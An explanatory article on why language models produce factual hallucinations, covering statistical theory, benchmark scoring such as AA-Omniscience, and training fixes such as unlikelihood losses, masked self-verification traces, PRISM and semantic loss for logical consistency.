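# Training constraints and input restrictions for reducing factual hallucination in language models

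## What is a factual hallucination, and why does ordinary training produce it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. It answers questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, but some of what it states is false. It may cite a court case or scientific article that doesn't exist, or give a birthday that is five months off. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites the case of lawyers who had to pay $5,000 after submitting legal research with invented cases that they had believed were real.

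A factual hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or has no support in the world or in the supplied source. Definitions vary. OpenAI's plain-language research summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), uses the word for untrue answers that a model gives confidently. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also include fluent text that is unfaithful to its context. The term excludes fiction written on request. It also excludes gibberish, because hardly anyone would believe it.

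A model's output can be judged against the world or against a source the user supplies, and these two standards can disagree. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a newspaper article that puts a company's profit at 30 million. If the summary gives 13 million, it departs from its source, and anyone with the article can catch the error. If the article's own figure is wrong, a faithful summary repeats the falsehood, while a summary with the true figure has no support in the article. Kalai and Vempala call it closed-domain hallucination when a model departs from a document it was given, and open-domain hallucination when it has no such document. They see no statistical reason why closed-domain errors must occur, since a program that can compare the output with the source can also filter out the mismatches. Most of the theory concerns the open-domain case, where a user simply asks for a fact and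 there is no source to compare the answer with.

### How a model learns to write

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by drawing one token using these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. The first stage of training, pretraining, fits the probabilities to a huge body of existing text. At each position, the training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. This is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training minimises the average of these values, a loss called cross-entropy, which has no term for whether the text is true.

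Good prediction and truthful writing are different goals. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that offers "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, but a program that invents whole sentences of this kind will write mostly false ones, because hardly any combination of person, dish, place and day matches a real meal.

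Kalai and Vempala argue that a model would have the same problem with hallucination if it generated a whole page at once. They are responding to researchers who blame word-by-word generation, in which a model can produce an opening that has no truthful ending. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training on next tokens and training on whole documents are therefore the same statistical task, limits on computation aside.

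Developers then alter the pretrained model, or base model, in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on example prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns to imitate the answers. The loss is usually cross-entropy again, with the example answer as the text to predict.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers and a grader gives each one a reward. Training then makes high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's preferences, or an automatic check against a known answer. RL often includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This KL penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before RL began.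 It keeps the text fluent and discourages odd answers that happen to receive high rewards. A large penalty also tends to preserve any tendency to guess that the reference model had.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) requires no change to the model's training. A search program fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model receives them along with the question. It can then use those documents as well as what it learned in training.

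### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, set out to explain why pretraining yields errors even when the training text contains none. They compare writing with a task that looks easier, which is to read a finished statement and say whether it is valid. Half of the statements in this test come from the training distribution and are all valid. The other half are errors, picked uniformly at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can act as the judge: look up the probability that the model gives to a statement, and accept the statement if that probability exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any base model,

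error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, so the share of all errors it accepts cannot exceed the total probability that the model gives to those accepted errors. The judge rejects a valid statement when the model gives it too little probability. If these rejected statements make up 30% of real text, then about 30% of a calibrated model's output also consists of low-probability statements. Only a small part of that output can be valid, at most V/E, because there are V valid statements and each low-probability one has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality, with a factor of 2 because valid statements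 and errors each make up half of the test.

For a question about someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about half a percent. If the training text never mentions the birthday, no judge can tell the right date from the wrong ones, and a model that keeps naming dates will mostly name wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

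The argument depends on calibration, which means agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. The δ in the inequality measures a much weaker form of calibration. It compares the share of real text to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold of 1/E with the share of the model's own output above that threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the cross-entropy loss when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If δ were not zero, some such scaling would lower the loss further, so training that has settled at a minimum should leave δ small. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model was well calibrated and RL made the calibration worse.

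Errors also have more ordinary causes. Models copy falsehoods from their training text, some prompts resemble nothing in that text, and some models are poor at a task. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 over ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

### Facts that turn up once

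The inequality gives a numerical prediction for what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that would let someone work out an unseen one from the others. Birthdays are arbitrary in this sense, unlike sums. A calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, one should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

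Facts that appear only once in the training text matter because of a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist nets 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only specimen of their species in the net. When so many species have been caught only once, others have probably not been caught at all, and Turing's method estimates about a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. The same method applies to facts in a text. The share that appear only once estimates the share of future questions that will ask about facts the text never mentioned. When such a question asks for a birthday, a model that imitates its training text can only guess a date, because people in that text state birthdays far more often than they admit to not knowing them.

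A model that perfectly memorized its training text would get every once-seen fact right and would still err at about the singleton rate, because of the facts missing from that text. The theorem therefore does not identify the once-seen facts as the errors. Real models memorize imperfectly, though, and a single mention leaves little to learn from. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom err on facts that the text repeats often, such as Einstein's birthday.

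The exact theorem subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate: 2/E, where E is now the number of wrong answers per question; a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples; and δ. For birthdays and a billion examples, the first two terms add up to about one percentage point, so if the singleton rate is 20%, a calibrated model's error rate is at least about 19%. With a million examples, the sampling term alone is nearly 12 points, so the guarantee is much weaker. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate exceeds the singleton rate by at most 13/√N, so for large N the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on such facts.

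### The earlier bound and its assumptions

Kalai and Vempala had already proved a bound of this kind for a simpler setting, without prompts and without "I don't know" as an answer. With at least 99% probability over the training data,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where the monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents n.

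The bound requires many assumptions. The world does not change, and the training documents are independent draws from it. Each document contains at most one "factoid", a piece of information that is either true or false, and all factoids in the training data are true. False factoids far outnumber true ones. The last assumption, regularity, is that given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. People who eat the same lunch every day violate regularity, because a document about their lunch on Monday makes it possible to guess what they ate on Tuesday.

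Several of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in reality, which strengthens the result, since falsehoods in the data and awkward prompts would only add errors. The regularity assumption can instead make the bound overstate the errors, because a model can infer some unseen facts if real facts follow more of a pattern than the assumption allows. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, shows that without regularity's assumption of equal expected frequency, the correction for the ratio of facts to falsehoods grows in proportion to the size of the training corpus, and past a certain size the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination.

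Kalai and Vempala's theorem explains some kinds of hallucination but not others. For example, if half of all posts about somebody's lunch appear only once, a calibrated model should get about half of its lunch statements wrong. Article titles rarely appear only once, because authors advertise their work and each title is repeated on websites, in indexes and in other people's references. The theorem therefore gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references, even though invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

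### What the bounds leave open

Neither result supports the common conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain, which means declining to answer when it lacks the knowledge, for example by saying "I don't know". Both bounds subtract miscalibration, and abstaining can produce any amount of it. A model that says "I don't know" to every question makes no errors. If people in the training text give that reply to 5% of such questions, the model gives it twenty times as often as they do, δ is 0.95, and the guaranteed error rate drops to zero. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers from a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

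The results rule out a base model that both matches the statistics of its training text and never errs on arbitrary facts. Removing the errors means departing from those statistics, which is a large part of what post-training is for. Kalai and Vempala describe current practice as lowering the hallucination rate but worsening calibration. Calibration here refers to how well the model matches the statistics of text. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure predicts poorly what people write, though it may still estimate its own reliability very well.

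Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors survive post-training because of how the field grades its models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets 4 right, and scores 64, but makes 36 false statements.

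Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found strict right-or-wrong grading in nine. The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. RAG does not remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds no answer, guessing still scores better on average than abstaining. Deducting points for wrong answers would remove it, because abstaining would then score better when the model's confidence is below a certain level. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala (2025) says that post-training also penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

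This is hard to dispute as arithmetic about a test-taker. Whether developers tune their models to such tests closely enough to produce the behaviour is an empirical question, and the paper's evidence that they do is a survey of benchmarks rather than a training experiment.

Some hallucinations also occur even when the model has encoded the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, added one fact that excludes one of them, and asked models which scientist was meant. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% in the "names-only" version of the test. Many of the errors occurred even though the same model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts one at a time. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) reports a study by Google Research and the Technion which found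 that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95–98% of the facts tested but fail to recall about a third of them without extra reasoning. "I don't know" is a poor remedy for errors like these because it would be an over-refusal, an abstention on a question that the model could have answered correctly.

### Counting wrong answers

A model that always abstains is never wrong, so a count of errors is hard to interpret without coverage, the share of questions the model attempts. The wrong-answer rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions, while the conditional hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. The same model can do very well on one of these rates and very badly on the other.

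Both rates can be worked out from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The models get no documents and no search tool. The instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a), and the scores follow:

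net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

conditional hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

A partially correct reply is accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8. It does not change the net score. Artificial Analysis calls the conditional rate the "hallucination rate", which readers can easily mistake for the share of a model's answers that are false.

In November 2025 only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly (39% against 36%), but its conditional rate of 81% meant that it also gave about 49 wrong answers in every 100 questions. A model that always abstained would have scored 0 and come fourth, a weakness of the metric that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points because of its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro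 tops new AI reliability benchmark*. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports that its conditional rate was 88%.

The current version dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and 79% of answers right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest conditional hallucination rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third lowest, at 8%. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. The rise in net score from 4.8 to 67 in a year therefore, if anything, understates the progress.

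Under these formulas, the leader's 79 right answers in 100 and net score of 67 imply 12 wrong answers and 9 partial answers or abstentions. Its conditional rate is therefore 12 wrong out of 21 not correct, or about 57%, though the published figures are rounded and the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. A model with 50 right answers and a conditional rate of 4% would get only 2 of the other 50 questions wrong.

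| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, from its published scores | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | about 57% |
| Imagined cautious model | 50 | 2 | 48 | 48 | 4% |
| Imagined model with little knowledge | 5 | about 8 | about 87 | about −3 | 8% |
| Model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives 12 false answers to the 100 questions, far fewer than a "57% hallucination rate" suggests. That rate covers only the questions it doesn't answer correctly, where it gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains. The cautious model gives 29 fewer right answers and 10 fewer wrong ones, so it is preferable only if one wrong answer does more harm than about three right answers do good. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. A wrong answer may deserve far more weight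 than that in medicine or law, and less when the user is only curious.

AA-Omniscience has limits as a benchmark. GPT-5 wrote the questions, which are in English and rely heavily on sources from English-speaking countries. They ask for short answers from memory, so the results do not apply directly to long texts or to systems with search. Artificial Analysis still gives the conditional rate a 5% weight in its general ranking of models, alongside 10% for accuracy on the same questions. A mainstream ranking therefore penalizes guessing to some extent, as Kalai and colleagues had urged.

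### Where one can intervene

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts the causes of hallucination and their remedies by stage: data, training, or answering. Remedies that change the training or restrict the input are applied at five points.

- Loss: developers can add a loss term, an extra quantity in the number that training minimises, so that unsupported statements become costly.
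- Constraint: they can impose a condition that training or generation is meant to satisfy, such as a logical rule or a cap on an error measure.
- Training facts: they can choose which facts the SFT examples contain, since facts that are new to the model may teach it to fabricate.
- Reward: in RL they can deduct points for wrong answers and treat "I don't know" more kindly than an error.
- Input: they can set an input restriction, a limit on what the model receives, through instructions, permitted sources or accepted questions.

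## How do extra loss terms discourage unsupported statements?

Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log p(target) at each token of an example answer. If the example says that an engineer was born in 1931, training raises the probability of "1931" after "born in", whether or not the model learned anything about this engineer in pretraining. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stick to What You Know* that such an example teaches both how to answer this kind of question and facts that the model may not have. A model that fails to learn the facts can still learn to state a year.

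This loss depends only on the probability of the target token, so it is the same whether the remaining probability is on a harmless synonym or a false date. An extra loss term can treat the two differently, but only if someone has marked the false date as false.

### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. They added a penalty on unwanted tokens c:

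unlikelihood loss = −Σ log(1 − p(c))

Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, and after "The bridge opened in" a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "1932", 0.6 to the false "1923" and 0.1 to everything else. The ordinary loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20, and the penalty on "1923" is −log 0.4, or 0.92. If training lowers the probability of "1923" to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.11. If that probability were 0.99, the penalty would be 4.6. A weight, α, sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss.

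Probabilities must add up to one, so whatever "1923" loses goes to other tokens, including wrong ones. Ordinary training lowers the score of every token except the target. Welleck and colleagues show that, with α = 1, the penalty instead raises the scores of these other tokens once the unwanted token has a probability above one half. In the bridge example, a training step then raises the score of "1932", but also of "1924", "1933" and every other unmarked token. In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) identify this as a defect of the method and add that when the loss penalises several tokens at once, it may fail to make some of them less likely.

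Their own loss compares the score s of each unwanted token directly with that of the target, and leaves all other tokens alone:

contrastive token loss = log(1 + Σ exp(s(c) − s(target)))

In tests on repetition in GPT-2, an early language model, repeated four-token sequences made up 51% of the text after ordinary training, 34% with the token-level unlikelihood loss and 0.8% with the contrastive loss. However, the contrastive loss made the model much worse at predicting short passages, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 26 to 64. For factual errors, the contrastive loss also requires the right token as well as the wrong one, while unlikelihood requires only the wrong one.

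### Contrast with a false version of the sentence

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, applied the idea to facts. Their method, MixCL, replaces a phrase in a correct passage with one of the same type from a misleading passage. For example, in a sentence about the footballer Thierry Henry, it replaces his birthplace, "Paris", with "Montreal, Quebec, Canada". The loss is −log p for tokens from the correct passage and −log(1 − p) for the swapped-in tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token.

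People had already marked the correct passages in the dataset. The misleading passages came from a search program or from the model itself, and an automatic checker removed any that agreed with the correct passage. Three experts judged replies on 100 examples with topics from the training data and 100 with new topics. On the familiar topics, they rated 89% of MixCL's replies factual, compared with 76% for plain BART, the model it was built on. On new topics, the figures were 87% and 82%. A version of BART that retrieved passages scored 89% on familiar topics and 91% on new ones, so MixCL did no better than retrieval. Sun and colleagues also list forgetting as a limitation, even though they kept part of the pretraining loss to counter it.

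Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* that artificial errors such as swapped phrases often don't resemble the errors models make. They had four small models summarise news articles and dialogues, then asked GPT-4o to mark every span that the source did not support. In one summary, Robert provides a shop's address, but in the source dialogue he asks Pam to text it to him.

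Huang and colleagues compared three ways of using these labels. The first was the unlikelihood loss, which levels off at zero as a marked token's probability approaches zero. The second, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary loss on the marked tokens. This loss falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training can keep suppressing a token that the model would never write anyway. The third fine-tunes a copy of the model on bad summaries and subtracts the resulting changes in its weights. All three produced more faithful summaries than fine-tuning on good summaries alone. Unlikelihood worked best and was the least sensitive to the weight of the penalty. GPT-4o, which produced the labels, also supplied one of the three evaluation scores, and that score may favour models trained on its labels.

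### A learned prompt with several loss terms

*Towards Lightweight Reliability* (Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) trains a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that the system places before the user's question, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the prompt contains 40 vectors. Training adjusts about 1.2 million numbers, equal to 0.009% of the model's size.

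Each question in one part of the training data comes with a false answer h and a true answer f. The loss also uses an abstention a, such as "I don't know":

contrastive term = (1 − μ) CE(a) + μ CE(f) − λ CE(h) + β KL

CE is the average cross-entropy over the tokens of an answer, so minimizing −λ CE(h) raises the loss on the false answer by gradient ascent. As μ rises from 0.4 to 0.9 during Gemma's training, the weight on the true answer grows and the weight on abstaining falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so that the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer. The KL penalty keeps the model's output close to what it would write without the soft prompt. A separate utility term, CE(f) plus a stronger KL penalty, applies to 27,000 ordinary trivia questions and protects the model's ability to answer them.

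The 8,600 false answers came from two benchmarks, HaluEval and TruthfulQA, so they are plausible falsehoods rather than errors Gemma itself had made. The schedule also doesn't adjust for what the model knows, so early in training "I don't know" gets the larger weight even on questions the model could answer.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared the method with the unmodified model and with written prompts, one of which asked the model to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know. They didn't include a fine-tuned model in the comparison. For Gemma, they used the pretrained version, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so the written prompts were a weak baseline.

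Gemma's wrong-answer rate fell by 1 to 4 percentage points on all five tests, and its share of right answers rose by at most 1.3 points. On TruthfulQA, the wrong-answer rate fell from 67.7% to 65.9%, a difference of four questions out of 217. Results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, varied more. On WebQuestions, a set of real search queries, its wrong answers fell from 52% to 41% and its right answers rose from 45% to 52%. On two other tests, its wrong-answer rate rose by about a point because it abstained less often. On medical questions, its wrong and right answers both fell by 3 points.

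### Leaving false text out of the loss

Loss masking, a milder method than a penalty, removes chosen tokens from the sum that training minimises. The model still reads those tokens as context but isn't trained to produce them. An older alternative keeps the whole loss and labels the examples. In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) trained a model to write short biographies from tables of facts, tagging each example by how much of its text the table did not support. When she requested the lowest level of unsupported text, human raters found 66% to 76% of the sentences faithful, depending on how she had measured support, compared with 51% without tags.

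Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, use masking to teach a model to check itself. Their method, VeriFY, fine-tunes a model on written traces of the following steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A stronger model writes a related question that tests the answer.
3. The model answers the related question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, now with the related question and answer in view.
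5. A judge model states whether the first and second answers to the original question agree. If they do, the trace ends with the answer, and otherwise with an abstention.

In one example, the model is asked who was US president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared. It first answers Eisenhower. When the question is rephrased, it answers Truman, which is correct, and it repeats that answer on returning to the original question. Because the two answers disagree, the trace ends with an abstention. This trains the model to abstain on a question it has just answered correctly.

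Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to write the false statement about Eisenhower in the trace. Altinisik and colleagues therefore mask false stages. "Minimal masking" drops only those stages from the loss, while "span masking" drops everything up to and including the last false one. They use reference answers from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, to identify false answers to the original question. For the related question, two judge models must agree on the answers.

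According to the paper's summary, hallucination fell by between 9.7% and 53.3%, and recall by between 0.4% and 5.7%. Recall is the number of right answers divided by the sum of right answers and over-refusals. Altinisik and colleagues count an over-refusal when the trained model declines a question that the original model answered correctly. The detailed results vary much more widely. The table gives wrong and right answers as percentages of all questions, before and after training with span masking. The training did not use HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

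| Model | TriviaQA, wrong | TriviaQA, right | HotpotQA, wrong | HotpotQA, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.8 → 19.6 | 58.5 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 32.6 | 28.1 → 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.5 → 19.1 | 55.5 → 52.2 | 53.5 → 31.8 | 22.3 → 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.4 → 12.7 | 63.5 → 62.4 | 35.0 → 23.0 | 21.4 → 18.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 42.8 → 10.4 | 57.1 → 51.7 | 72.3 → 20.9 | 27.1 → 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2 → 10.5 | 67.1 → 61.1 | 58.9 → 21.8 | 31.5 → 24.8 |
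| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8 → 9.7 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 32.4 → 28.9 | 32.2 → 28.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.0 → 10.0 | 77.0 → 74.7 | 46.7 → 25.9 | 37.0 → 30.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.1 → 7.2 | 76.8 → 70.9 | 62.1 → 21.7 | 37.6 → 29.0 |

Wrong answers fell by between 11% (Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA) and 76% (Gemma-3-4B on TriviaQA). Recall fell by between about 6% (Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA) and 33% (Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA), so the smallest loss is about as large as the largest one in the summary. On two further sets of unfamiliar questions, NQ-Open and FreshQA, the share of wrong answers fell by 6 to 47 points and the share of right answers by 3 to 10 points.

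VeriFY still compares well with knowledge probing, a simpler kind of fine-tuning that replaces each of the model's wrong answers with "I don't know". On TriviaQA, Gemma-3-12B answered 62.4% of questions correctly and 6.4% incorrectly after knowledge probing. With VeriFY, it answered 70.9% correctly, which is 8.5 points higher, and 7.2% incorrectly, which is 0.8 points higher.

The contribution of masking itself is less clear. Compared with training on the complete traces, span masking led three of the eight models to give more right answers and fewer wrong ones on TriviaQA. The other five gave more of both, so masking mainly made them answer more often.

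The traces also have to suit the model being trained. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on traces from a Qwen model, it abstained on only 1.5% of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 77.8% to 79.9%.

### Limiting confidence in doubtful claims

Many fine-tuning examples teach style and reasoning well but contain claims that may be false. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) aims to keep that benefit without teaching the model full confidence in the claims. An automatic pipeline extracted 3.3 million small factual claims from about 266,000 answers by DeepSeek-V3 and marked the words that state them. Each sentence has a risk score between 0 and 1, and a sentence that relies on a riskier one takes the higher score. The method uses no outside documents to check the claims.

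PRISM keeps the ordinary loss on every token. On the words that state a claim, it adds

λ × risk × −log(1 − p(target))

The extra term is the unlikelihood loss applied to the target token itself, so it lowers the same probability that the standard loss raises. Suppose λ is 0.1, the value that worked best, the risk is 0.2, and claims make up a third of the text. The two effects then cancel when the target's probability reaches about 94%, so the model still learns the claim, but training does not push its confidence above that level.

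The penalty applies only if the target is already the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability is multiplied by (1 − risk). For example, if the target has a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up has 0.1, a risk of 0.2 would lower the target to 0.56 and raise the runner-up to about 0.15, so the penalty applies. A risk of 0.8 would lower the target to 0.14 and raise the runner-up to about 0.29, so the penalty does not apply. Xu and colleagues included this condition so that training would not steer the model towards a different answer. Oddly, this means that a claim with the maximum risk of 1 never receives a penalty.

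Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, PRISM raised the average score on three factual tests from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. It also scored 0.1 to 5.8 points higher than SEAL, which gives the model a special token for rejecting doubtful targets, and NOVA, which filters out unfamiliar examples. The average on general tests rose too, but Llama lost about 3 points each on general knowledge and instruction-following, and Qwen3-8B lost 2 points on school mathematics.

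The half-point gain for Qwen3-4B depends on λ, since the model's factual average was below that of ordinary fine-tuning when λ was 0.01 or 0.5. The choice of tests is a larger problem. In two of them, the model received five retrieved passages with each question, and the third checks text against a reference document. The scores therefore measure how well a model uses a source, and provide little evidence about whether it invents facts when it has none.

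### Errors without labels and facts without a source

All these methods need labels, and a label may cover more text than the error. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) gives the example "born in 2002", in which only the last token, "02", may be wrong. A penalty on the whole phrase also discourages "born in", which is harmless.

Errors that a model makes consistently are harder to label. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) describes a method for removing false memories that weights each token by two signals: a verifier's estimate of whether evidence supports the surrounding words, and how little probability the model gives the token over repeated runs. When the model consistently gives a false token full probability, the second signal is zero, so only the verifier can catch the error. VeriFY has a similar gap. Its training contains no examples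 of confident, stable errors because Altinisik and colleagues discarded every trace in which the model gave a wrong answer and then kept it. TriviaQA has an answer key that exposes such errors, but most questions that people ask a chatbot don't have one.

Some training methods don't need labels on individual tokens. Losses built from logical rules penalise answers that contradict one another, and reinforcement learning can reward abstaining. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that self-distillation, which keeps a model close to its own earlier outputs, protects old knowledge while the model learns new facts.

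Even a perfectly accurate label only marks a statement as wrong, without giving the correct answer. Suppose a model has never learned when a bridge opened, and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "1923", 0.2 to "1928" and 0.05 to the correct "1932". According to the gradient Xu and colleagues derive, penalizing "1923" raises each alternative's score in proportion to its current probability, so the false "1928" gets four times as large an increase as the true "1932". VeriFY avoids this by directing the model to abstain, and the soft prompt's loss supplies the true answer for its training questions. Neither method can provide the answer to a new question about a fact the model never learned.

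## Can logical rules and numerical limits be enforced during training?

A token-level penalty works only where someone has marked the false words, but logic can expose an error without such marks. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, report that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. One of these answers must be false, and a training program can penalise the pair without a label showing which one.

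Developers can add a logical rule like this one, or a numerical limit on errors, to the loss with a fixed weight. They can also adjust the weight during training based on how well the model meets the requirement.

### A loss for breaking a rule

For this purpose, a model's belief in a statement is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. Semantic loss measures how far a set of beliefs is from satisfying a rule:

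semantic loss = −log(probability that the beliefs satisfy the rule)

The calculation treats the model's probabilities for each statement as independent and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false that the rule permits. For example, the rule might be "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly", and the model might assign a probability of 0.9 to "is a bird" and 0.6 to "can fly".

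| "Is a bird" | "Can fly" | Probability | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | yes |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | no |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | yes |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | yes |

The probabilities of the permitted outcomes add up to 0.64, so the loss is 0.45. Raising the belief in "can fly" to 0.96 would lower the loss to 0.04. Cutting the belief in "is a bird" to 0.1 would also lower it to 0.04, but this would make the model consistent by replacing a correct belief with a wrong one.

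Which belief changes more during training depends on how strongly the model holds each one at the start. Suppose the scores behind the two beliefs can move independently. If the model starts at 0.9 for "is a bird" and 0.6 for "can fly", a training step raises the score for "can fly" six times as much as it lowers the score for "is a bird". If it starts at 0.6 and 0.1, the step lowers the score for "is a bird" four times as much as it raises the score for "can fly". The model is therefore most at risk of unlearning a truth where its knowledge is already weak.

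The model can't reduce its loss this way when the fact is known. If the training data record that an albatross is a bird, only the first row of the table remains acceptable, and the loss becomes −log 0.54, or 0.62. Cutting the probability of "is a bird" to 0.1 would raise the loss to 2.81. The loss is now the same as ordinary cross-entropy on both statements, so the label for "is a bird" in effect also supplies a label for "can fly".

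Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced semantic loss for image classifiers. They proved that, up to a constant factor, it is the only function that satisfies a short list of axioms. For example, two logically equivalent wordings of a rule must give the same loss, and a stricter rule cannot give a lower one. Their simplest rule was that every image belongs to exactly one class, which allowed the classifier to learn from images without labels. Semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4% when only 100 handwritten digits were labelled, but only from 99.34% to 99.36% when all the images were labelled.

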